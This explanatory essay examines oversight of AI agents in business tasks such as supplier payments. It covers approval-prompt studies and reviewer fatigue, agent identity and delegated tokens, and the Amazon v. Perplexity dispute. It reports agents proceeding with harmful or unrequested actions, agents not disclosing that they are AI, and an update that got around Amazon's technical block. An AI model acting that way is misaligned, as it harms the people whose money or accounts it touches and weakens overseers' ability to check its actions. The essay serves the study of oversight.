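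More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office tests. A repeat of the egg purchase is probably less likely now, but the tests are OpenAI's own, and a company's accounting software may look quite different from the websites in them.

An agent can also take a step that the same model would reject if asked separately. *SEAM* (2026) compares agents' actions on harmful tasks with the same model's answer when shown the same view and asked whether to stop or proceed. Across five model configurations, the agents confirmed between 16% and 68% of the harmful items that the model had said to stop. A company could therefore put a separate check before certain buttons instead of trusting the agent to ask mid-task, provided the check doesn't stop too many harmless steps.

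### Do people catch the wrong step?

People pay attention when an agent asks them an explicit question. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people watch recordings of Operator on test websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box. When Operator stopped to ask a question, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was doing. Between questions, they mostly accepted its choices until something looked odd.

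Participants avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising an agent than when doing the task alone. For example, they avoided the ticked consent box 80% of the time as supervisors and 33% of the time on their own. They avoided four designs every time in both conditions, and two less often as supervisors. Some of the avoidance came from participants abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, which in accounts payable would mean an unpaid invoice. Supervisors also saw less of the page. One said of the product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones".

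Users who read an approval prompt can still judge it wrongly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or deny every action. The prompts gave the recipient, data or amount in plain language, but the group blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

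That figure is a rough guide to how many errors a reviewer catches. Seven of the 18 actions were bad, a far higher share than a clerk would meet at work, so participants had more reason to stay alert. But some may have approved a bad action because they welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 people in this group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the other bad actions.

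Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions in those prompts, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the study can't show this, and Yan did not assign everyone to this group at random. A standing limit on amounts or payees should work better, because it applies without asking the user again.

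People may also check the wrong thing. In one test task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants had Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent, put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

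The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. TaskVM's users had also trusted the agent more without correcting it more often.

### Attention fades

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Perplexity, another developer, reported the same problem to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

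The largest test comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers had no files of their own at risk, so people at work may well do better. Anthropic was also arguing for automated review, which gave it an interest in the result.

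Code review provides more evidence on fading attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among reviewers whose approval rate for AI-written code changed noticeably over time, 65% became more lenient and 35% stricter. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe supervising an agent less closely as their confidence in it grows.

This does more harm because people don't notice that they have stopped checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the standard checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed half of the defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This comparison included only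 six people, so it is at best suggestive.

### 10,000 prompts a year

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 confirmation prompts a year, one in 500 is for a step that is wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those, about the rate in Yan's study:

*10,000 / 500 = 20 wrong steps*

*20 × (1 − 0.60) = 8 approved by mistake*

Over 250 working days, the reviewer sees 40 prompts a day and a wrong one about every two and a half weeks. If the reviewer does no better than Anthropic's testers, he or she approves 17 of the 20 wrong prompts.

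These figures assume that the agent always asks. If it fails to ask in 9% of cases, spread evenly, about two of the 20 wrong steps never reach the reviewer. The reviewer catches about 11 of the remaining 18, so about nine wrong steps go through in total.

Even so, the reviewer may be worth paying for. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 prompts a year takes 22 hours. If the reviewer catches 12 errors, that is less than two hours of work per error, a small expense if one of the errors is a payment of 18,400 euros to a fraudster. But eight seconds is hardly enough to compare an account number with an email, and at two minutes per prompt the reviews would take 333 hours a year.

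A manager can't tell from the approval rate how carefully reviewers are checking. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of these prompts, and one who never looked would approve 100%. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

### Asking less often, about larger steps

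The agent could instead group ten steps into one question. The reviewer would then see 1,000 questions a year, and about one in 50 would contain an error. Whether this helps depends on how well people judge the larger question. The shares in this table are assumptions, except that the second is close to the result of Anthropic's test:

| Arrangement | Questions a year | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass |
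|---|---|---|---|
| One step per question | 10,000 | 60% | 8 |
| One step per question, tired reviewer | 10,000 | 14% | 17 |
| Ten steps per question, reviewer uses the extra time | 1,000 | 80% | 4 |
| Ten steps per question, error lost among the others | 1,000 | 40% | 12 |

Some evidence supports the third row. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single permission requests, so they seem to engage more with plans. But a user may reject a plan without having found an error in it, because they want something done differently.

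Yan's study is less encouraging. For a third group, a model approved the actions it judged safe and showed people only the other ten of the 18, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than people who saw all 18. However, its members spent only about two minutes in total on permission decisions, so fatigue had little time to affect them.

The timing of the question also matters. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. If the task includes a payment, a confirmation at the end comes too late because the money has already been sent.

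In accounts payable, the agent could sensibly show its user one weekly list of, say, 40 invoices due, with the amount and account for each, and ask separately about any account that has changed since the last payment. It should not need to ask before typing into a draft, opening a page or, in most cases, responding to a cookie banner. A clerk who has dismissed 30 prompts about such steps before lunch is likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it concerns a payment of 18,400 euros.

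### What the prompt has to show

Suppose the agent is about to press "Pay", and the clerk reads this:

```
I've updated Northgate Paper's details and the invoice
is ready to pay, as you asked. Continue?
```

Every word may be true, and the clerk still can't make an informed decision. Compare a prompt that an ordinary program fills in from the payment page:

```
PAY THIS INVOICE?
recipient     Northgate Paper (supplier 2208), invoice 7731
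amount        EUR 18,400.00
to account    DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
              changed today at 10:02
              last payment went to DE75 5121 0800 1245 1261 99
consequence   leaves the queue at 17:00; after that, only
              the recipient can return the money
read from     payment page, 10:02:29 (picture attached)
```

This gives the exact recipient, amount, account and consequence. The values come from the live screen because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake, as the log did with the garlic puffs and fries. The date of the last change and the earlier account come from the supplier's record.

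Approval prompts often leave out what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect. A user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains. A prompt that shows only "Click at 902, 688" also leaves out what the click will do.

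Sometimes steps that are acceptable on their own are dangerous in combination. For example, changing a supplier's account and then paying an invoice within a minute can send the money to a fraudster. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each proposed action to the earlier ones and states their combined effect. In the example above, the line "changed today at 10:02" serves this purpose.

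The approval should then cover only those values. If the amount or account on the page changes before the click, the program should discard the approval and ask again. It also helps if the clerk can do more than accept or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a form of review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets the person correct the values or add information before the agent acts.

Even a good prompt has limits. A web page can disguise relevant information, such as a fee or a condition, and the supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study avoided such designs only a third of the time. A prompt also can't replace the phone call to Northgate Paper, so when an account has changed, the prompt should require the name of the person who made the call.

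### The case for fewer prompts, and the reply

Anthropic makes the strongest case for asking people less. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test (89%), and did equally well in long and short sessions. People caught only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involve users who had allowed all actions without prompting. Such users may be safer with an imperfect check that they leave on.

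An agent can ask for approval less often without being overseen less. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Relying on interruptions may be a better use of attention than approving each action in a long programming task, but it works less well for a payment, because a single click can send the money before anyone interrupts.

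The main reply is that Anthropic tested commands, and a command's text often shows that it is destructive. A click on "Pay" looks the same whether the account belongs to Northgate Paper or a thief. An automated check with access to the supplier's record could and should notice that the account is new, but a clerk can phone the supplier's accountant and get information the software doesn't have. People added almost nothing in Anthropic's test, where the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary prompt and nobody had to look anything up.

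Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally, and for some uses the law requires a competent human overseer. Human review is compatible with automated checks, which can handle the thousands of routine steps while a person decides the few that move money to a new account, send confidential data outside the company or permanently delete something.

The company should also measure how often that person catches errors, instead of borrowing Yan's 60%. Every few weeks, it could add a payment with a known error to the approval queue and have a program discard the payment if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know about these tests. Results will accumulate slowly, and even if a reviewer catches 12 of the first 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

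## Whose name is on the action, and must the website's owner agree?

The accounting software records only the login that made a payment, however carefully a manager approved it. If the agent works in a browser window where Okafor is already logged in, that login is Okafor's. An auditor who opens Northgate Paper's record a year later will find Okafor's name, but can't tell from it whether Okafor typed the new account number, asked an agent to type it, or was away while the agent did something nobody had asked for.

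Okafor may then get the blame for the agent's mistake. The confusion also lets a dishonest clerk change the number by hand and blame the agent.

### Four ways to log in

The same change could appear in the accounting software's log in four ways, depending on how the agent signs in:

```
supplier 2208, account changed, 10:02:14

   shared session         by D. Okafor
   service account        by FINANCE-AUTO
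   agent's own account    by AP-AGENT
   delegated access       by AP-AGENT for D. Okafor
```

In a shared session, the agent also has all of Okafor's permissions. If Okafor can export the supplier list or open the payroll screen, so can the agent, although invoice 7731 requires neither. An attacker who misleads the agent with a malicious email gets the same access. And if Keller's agent approves what Okafor's agent entered, the software records the actions of two people, even if both agents run on the same model and misread the same email.

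A service account is a login that belongs to a program. The company can restrict it to the few screens the job needs, and can close it without locking Okafor out. But several programs often share one service account, so "FINANCE-AUTO" in the log might mean the agent, a nightly bot or an old script. The log also doesn't show who asked for the change. HUD's rule that bots use the login of whoever starts them would identify that person, but it would bring back the shared session.

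Giving each agent its own account removes the first ambiguity, but an auditor still has to check the agent's log to learn that Okafor made the request.

Delegated access puts both names in one place. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020 on exchanging access tokens, separates it from impersonation. A token is a short-lived digital pass that a program presents with each request. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the agent from Okafor. Under delegation, the token has one field for the person and another for whoever is acting on that person's behalf. Simplified, it might contain this:

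```
sub      d.okafor                          the person
act      ap-agent                          who is acting
scope    edit bank account, supplier 2208
exp      10:15                             when it expires
```

If the agent passes the job to a second program, that program's name can go in front of the agent's, so the token also records the chain. A company can then apply a simple rule, where ∩ means "whatever is in both lists":

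*rights for this task = Okafor's rights ∩ the agent's rights*

If Okafor may enter payments of up to 50,000 euros and the agent up to 5,000, the limit is 5,000 euros when the agent acts for Okafor. When Okafor leaves the company, the agent can no longer act for Okafor.

This works much better through an API than through a screen. A typical login page accepts one username, and the browser then holds a session for that one account. A GUI agent can't present both names unless the maker of the accounting software has built a way to sign in on somebody's behalf. The practical choice for most GUI agents is therefore an account of their own, plus a log entry that records who asked. Each account may need a licence, and somebody has to close it when the agent is no longer used.

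### What NIST has and hasn't settled

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how agents should identify themselves, but it has not yet produced a guide that a company could follow. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and they want each agent linked to the user it acts for.

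Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that neither can later deny it. Most of the standards it lists deal with tokens, accounts and access rules. They would help an agent that signs in as itself, but they would not reveal an agent that uses the window where Okafor is already logged in.

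*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a blog post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

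The US government has the same problem with its own agents. Agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Vendors are already introducing their own controls. Nvidia's new safety platform for agents, described in Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026), combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring.

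Operating systems can also separate agents from their users. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a Windows 11 feature that gives agents their own accounts and a separate desktop. Windows can then apply different file permissions to the agent and to Okafor. But if the agent opens a browser on its own desktop and signs in to the accounting software with Okafor's password, the accounting software still records the agent's actions under Okafor's name. A company needs to separate the agent from the user in both the operating system and the application.

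Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of NIST's project. The company's agent falls into this group when it uses a customer's web portal.

### Banks had this argument first

The company can create an account called AP-AGENT on its own systems, but not on a customer's portal. The company's permission for the agent to work on that portal may not be enough, because the portal's owner may not want software working there.

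Banks and financial technology firms argued about this for years. Customers of firms such as Sofort in Germany and Yodlee in the United States handed over their online banking passwords, and the firm's software logged in, read the pages and, in Sofort's case, filled in a transfer. This is called screen scraping. The bank's log attributed the software's actions to the customer, and the software had access to everything the customer could see.

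Banks objected that customers were giving away their passwords, and that a bank couldn't tell such a service from the customer, or from a thief. The firms replied that banks were trying to shut out competitors. In 2016 Germany's competition authority largely sided with the firms, finding that banks had broken competition law with terms that barred customers from entering their PINs on such services.

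The EU settled the matter in two steps. Its second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, let authorised firms use a customer's payment account with the customer's consent, and banks could not insist on a contract first. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, most of which applied from September 2019, then set the technical terms:

- The firm has to identify itself to the bank, using a certificate that shows who it is and what its authorisation covers.
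- The bank has to provide a way in for identified firms. It can adapt the website its customers use or build a dedicated interface, in practice an API.
- A dedicated interface must be as available and perform as well as the customers' own, and the bank has to publish statistics on this every quarter.
- Except in emergencies, the bank must announce technical changes at least three months ahead.
- If the dedicated interface fails, firms may go back to the customers' screens. Five requests in a row without a reply within 30 seconds count as a sign of failure. National authorities can exempt a bank from offering this fallback if its interface is good enough.

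Firms that use the fallback must still identify themselves and keep a log for the regulator of the data they access. The regulation therefore allows firms to work through the screen, but not under the customer's name alone.

Identification itself worked, in that a bank can now tell which firm is asking for access. Many customers approve that access on the bank's own page without giving the firm a password. Britain adopted the same EU rules while it was a member and also ordered its nine largest banks to build to a common standard. Britain's system passed 15 million users in 2025.

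The quality of the interfaces was a constant complaint. In 2017 fintech firms campaigned to keep access through the screens because they expected banks to build poor APIs. The European Banking Authority opposed a compulsory fallback, but the European Commission kept it, with the exemption. The firms' concern had some basis, since in 2020 the Authority published an opinion on obstacles that banks put in their way, such as making customers type in their own account numbers. Firms also complained that customers had to authenticate again every 90 days, a period the EU later extended to 180 days. Banks resented having to build and run interfaces for their competitors for free.

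Both sets of rules are now changing. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which makes dedicated interfaces the normal route and gives customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have given. Because the agreement includes a long transition period, the 2018 regulation still governs access today.

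The United States has nothing as firm. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that required banks to share data with services their customers had chosen, free of charge and without the customer's password. A banking association sued at once. The bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the original in the meantime. Access to the data has depended largely on private agreements between banks and data companies, and some of those companies now pay for it.

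EU rules require third parties to identify themselves to banks, and require banks to give them access once they do. Online shops have no comparable duty to admit anyone's agent, and the largest of them has gone to court to keep one out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's description of how it works. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Comet appears to Amazon's servers as an ordinary browser in which a customer has logged in.

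Amazon and Perplexity had clashed before. According to a letter Amazon (2025) sent to Perplexity, the startup had bought goods through Amazon accounts it managed itself, which risked making it hard for customers to return products. Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store unless the companies reached terms. Giving an agent its own account is therefore not always better on another company's website.

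In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's assistant at work in customers' accounts, and it sued Perplexity that November. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon also alleges that a Perplexity manager denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company advertised it that way.

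Customers may shop on Amazon, and Perplexity's case is that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. In court, Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It called Amazon's threats bullying, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Amazon argues that agents need the site's permission. It wants agents that enter private customer accounts to identify themselves so that it can check whether they endanger customers, and it wants the right to refuse them. It compares this to food delivery apps, which it says take orders only for restaurants that have agreed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon also said that Comet sends sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

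Both comparisons are reasonable, but the agent differs from Safari because it chooses the product, and from a delivery app because it runs on the user's own computer.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected pages and destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order while it considered the case.

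Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. On 4 August, the three judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed them at all, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and the user is the one who enters Amazon's site with its help. They rejected the Californian claim for the same reason and cancelled the order. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested at the hearing in June that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

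The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law, which carries criminal penalties, might make ordinary people criminals for letting an agent shop for them.

The court's decision was narrower than a victory for user permission. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So the site's permission still matters, but the site has to enforce it by contract or by blocking the agent, and the customer would be the one breaching those terms.

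In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon could in theory pursue. Goldman also expects courts to examine more closely what each provider's software does, since a provider that does too much may become the one who accesses the site. Comet benefited from running on the user's machine, but many agents use a browser on their developer's servers, and a court could well decide differently about those.

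On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on 10 September. The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that this version relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If a court found that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would protect Perplexity much less.

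Amazon has meanwhile used its other remedy by blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. The block began on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to, so the August ruling made no practical difference to them.

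### Few agents identify themselves

Comet and Muse are not unusual. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Some of the 21 may disclose it without documenting it. For a basic check, a website would need an agent's stable user-agent string (the line of text a browser sends to identify itself) and the range of internet addresses the agent uses. Only seven of the 30 agents had published both.

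The string alone proves little because any program can copy it. Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes to confirm where the request came from. The signature does not show who the user is or whether they asked for this purchase.

Agents that don't announce themselves are hard to spot. Many run in a browser based on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and identify their browser with the same generic string as millions of people's browsers. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that a site can't distinguish them from human visitors by that string and their internet address. They can also solve some of the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

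Operators have a strong incentive not to declare their agents as AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compares how websites respond to visitors that declare themselves as AI and those that claim to be browsers. About one in five sites refused the declared agents. Most of the refusals matched no published policy and disappeared once the agent claimed to be a browser. A few intermediaries were responsible for these refusals, so some site owners may not know that their sites turn agents away.

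On most of the pages where agents were refused, the refusal also affected what they told their users. Someone who asks an agent to compare prices may get a worse answer because the agent was honest about its identity. The names that triggered the refusals could not be verified. A signed request might fare better, but the finding gives developers little reason to try.

### For and against making agents identify themselves

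The best argument for identifying agents is that somebody has to sort things out when an order goes wrong. If 40 customers dispute purchases in one week and the shop knows that the same agent made all of them, it can stop that agent and leave the customers' accounts open. Otherwise, the disputes look like mistakes by 40 separate customers. A portal that records "agent for D. Okafor" also gives the company using the agent a log that the agent did not write.

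However, a site that can recognise an agent can also block it for commercial reasons. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertisements that a rival's agent would skip. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had already told OpenAI's declared agent, "ChatGPT-User", to stay away. A site can turn away an agent that gives its name with one line in a file, whereas Amazon resorted to a technical barrier and a lawsuit against Comet. The appeals court thought that a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

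Journalists and researchers are affected as well as shoppers. In a brief in the case, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that they study online platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts. A platform they were investigating would have a motive to block any such tool that identified itself.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt in which each site would publish its terms, with separate entries for personal agents, paying subscribers' agents and programs that collect training data. This would at least replace unexplained refusals with rules that an agent can read before it starts. One weakness is that the site sorts visitors by what they declare about themselves, so those declarations need to be signed. A site could also still refuse everyone.

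The banking rules suggest that both sides will accept identification when it comes with a right of access. But extending those rules to the whole web would be a large step. Firms that access European bank accounts need authorisation and answer to a regulator, while shopping assistants face no such requirements. A shop also has better reasons than a bank to choose whom it deals with. A narrower duty seems more realistic, such as requiring a dominant platform to publish its reasons for refusing an agent and apply them to its own assistant too.

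A company whose agent sends invoices through a customer's portal can already ask the customer in writing to allow the agent and give it a separate login. Disguising the agent as Okafor would save a few minutes per invoice, but it would risk the customer relationship and leave a false record in the portal. If the customer says no, Okafor can enter the invoices by hand.

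## Is an API always easier to oversee than a screen?

A customer that lets an agent into its portal may also offer an API. If the agent uses the API, the log is easier to read, because each call names the fields that a click leaves out. But a readable log doesn't make the agent more accurate or limit what it can do. Experiments have tested accuracy, while the limits depend mostly on the login or key the company gives the agent.

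### The same tasks by both routes

*GUI vs. CLI* gave agents 440 desktop tasks to complete either through the screen or through typed commands that a separate toolkit provides for each application. Both groups had the same instructions, starting files and final checks. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds on average. The best command-line agent passed 48.2%, even though it ran on a newer model, but took 188 seconds.

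Most of that shortfall came from missing commands. The toolkit could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the points the checks looked for. After the researchers added the missing commands, the same agent passed 69.3%. They used the checks to find which commands were missing, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a company would get. Even with the additions, commands did worse than the screen on spreadsheets (41.7% against 61.1%) and in the web browser (35.3% against 88.2%).

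Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared the routes on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells one of the three. These are their results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Route | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 79.9% | $3.97 |
| Terminal, from which the agent calls the API | 78.7% | $1.22 |
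| One general tool that can send any API request | 79.2% | $0.25 |
| Ready-made set of narrow tools | 39.2% | $0.58 |
| Terminal and browser together | 81.4% | $2.22 |

Except for the narrow tools, the success rates are too close to tell apart, but the browser cost about 16 times as much as the general API tool.

On the ServiceNow tasks, an agent that could choose between the terminal and the browser solved 72.1%, no better than either route alone. Always picking the right route would have given 89.1%, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks through the terminal that it missed in the browser, and 51 in the browser that it missed through the terminal. Choosing better could not have closed the whole 17-point gap, because two runs by the same route would also solve somewhat different tasks.

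In other comparisons, the better interface depends on the tasks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, and command-line agents did better, in about half as many steps. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents restricted to the screen completed 70.65% of tasks, those restricted to structured tools 53.23%, and those with both 75.12%. *CUAWright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 10 of the 30 long tasks it attempted using only the terminal, and 19 of the 75 in which it also used the screen. The paper calls the terminal-only runs significantly better, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance, and the agent may have used only the terminal on easier tasks.

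In the cleanest test, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same model identical operations through a screen and through an API. Its scores differed by at most four points, and it did better with the screen on two of the four sets of tasks. The tasks involved moving through simulated rooms and marking objects in videos, so they are weak evidence about work such as processing invoices. Still, the result fits the others. The operations available to an agent seem to affect its success more than whether it works through a screen.

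### An API can fail silently too

Agents fail in different ways on the two routes. *GUI vs. CLI* examined 80 failed runs on the command line and 80 on the screen. Of the command-line failures, 94% came from commands that were missing or didn't behave as documented. Of the screen failures, 61% came from going wrong partway through a procedure and 39% from not finding the right control.

An API doesn't always report its failures. In ServiceNow, an administrator can act as another user with two clicks in the browser. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent tried to do this through the API. It found what looked like the right address, sent the request and received code 200, which means success on the web. But nothing had changed, because the feature depends on cookies in the browser. An auditor reading a log of that call would be misled, just as they would be by the "OK" in the click log.

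Field names can mislead as well. ERPNext has a setting called "so_required", and an agent might reasonably set it to 1 to make sales orders compulsory. But according to notes that one of the agents saved for itself, the value 1 allows invoices without a sales order. An agent that relied on the name would switch off a control, and the log would contain a valid request. Someone changing the setting on the screen would presumably see a label written for people.

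Bechard and colleagues also went through every request that changed data, looking for changes nobody had asked for. These were rare by either route.

### Checking the file instead of the screenshot

An agent can do its work by one route and check it by another. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes an agent, built on the company's openJiuwen software, that treats code and the GUI as equal options and can choose a command or a click at each step. It uses code when the result belongs in a file, and the screen when the result has to be in an open application. After saving a document, it can read the file back from disk with a program that lists details such as cell values, fonts and number formats. A screenshot shows only how the application displays the document, which may differ from the saved file.

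In November 2026 the team reported a success rate of 93.5% on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's own agent had scored 83.4% with the same model. The lead was larger for presentations (97.7% against 80.6%) and almost zero in the Chrome browser. Commands and extra looks at the screen did not count towards the limit of 100 actions per task, which may have raised the team's score.

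Yu and colleagues didn't test how much the file checks contributed. They did remove three other checks, including the fresh picture that the agent receives after each click. Without them, the agent completed 47 of 49 tasks instead of all 49, and neither failure traced back to a missing check. Removing the checks had a clearer effect on cost. On image-editing tasks, the agent asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61, and its runs cost 57% more.

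Reading a file back can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the task, as one of the two lost tasks shows. The task was to change uppercase letters to lowercase. The agent changed only passages that were all in capitals, but the expected document had no capitals at all. When the agent opened the saved file to check its work, the check passed because the file contained exactly what the agent had meant to put there.

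The design also helps overseers because clicks and commands go through the same layer of software, which can record, count or refuse them. For instance, it refuses a desktop action once the identical attempt has failed in the same way six times. Oversight is weaker during the agent's first pass over the computer, when it is supposed to look without changing anything. Only the model's instructions keep it from using the command line to make changes, whereas a read-only login would enforce that limit.

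### What the screen still protects

A clerk watching the screen can see that the agent has opened the wrong supplier's page, and can stop the agent if it is working slowly enough.

The application's own checks also apply when an agent works through the screen. A payment form may grey out "Pay" until a second person has approved the invoice, or warn that someone paid the same amount yesterday. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists coloured warnings and disabled buttons among the signals that help an agent recover from errors and that text interfaces lack. If the server enforces the application's rules, they apply to API calls too, but if only the form does, an API call can bypass them. A company can find out which is the case by sending a test copy of the software a few requests that the form would reject.

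Finally, an agent on the screen has only the rights of the account it uses. That is a weak limit if the account belongs to a finance director, but API keys can be worse. For the supplier payment, a company might have three ways to let the agent in:

```
administrator's API key    read, change or delete any record;
                           approve any payment
AP-AGENT on the screen     enter any supplier or payment;
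                           approve nothing
narrow API permission      pay approved invoices, to accounts
                           already on file, up to EUR 20,000
```

An API key with administrator rights is more dangerous than a screen login, and an API key with narrow permissions is safer than either. A company therefore can't judge whether an API would be safer than a screen without knowing which kind of key it would get.

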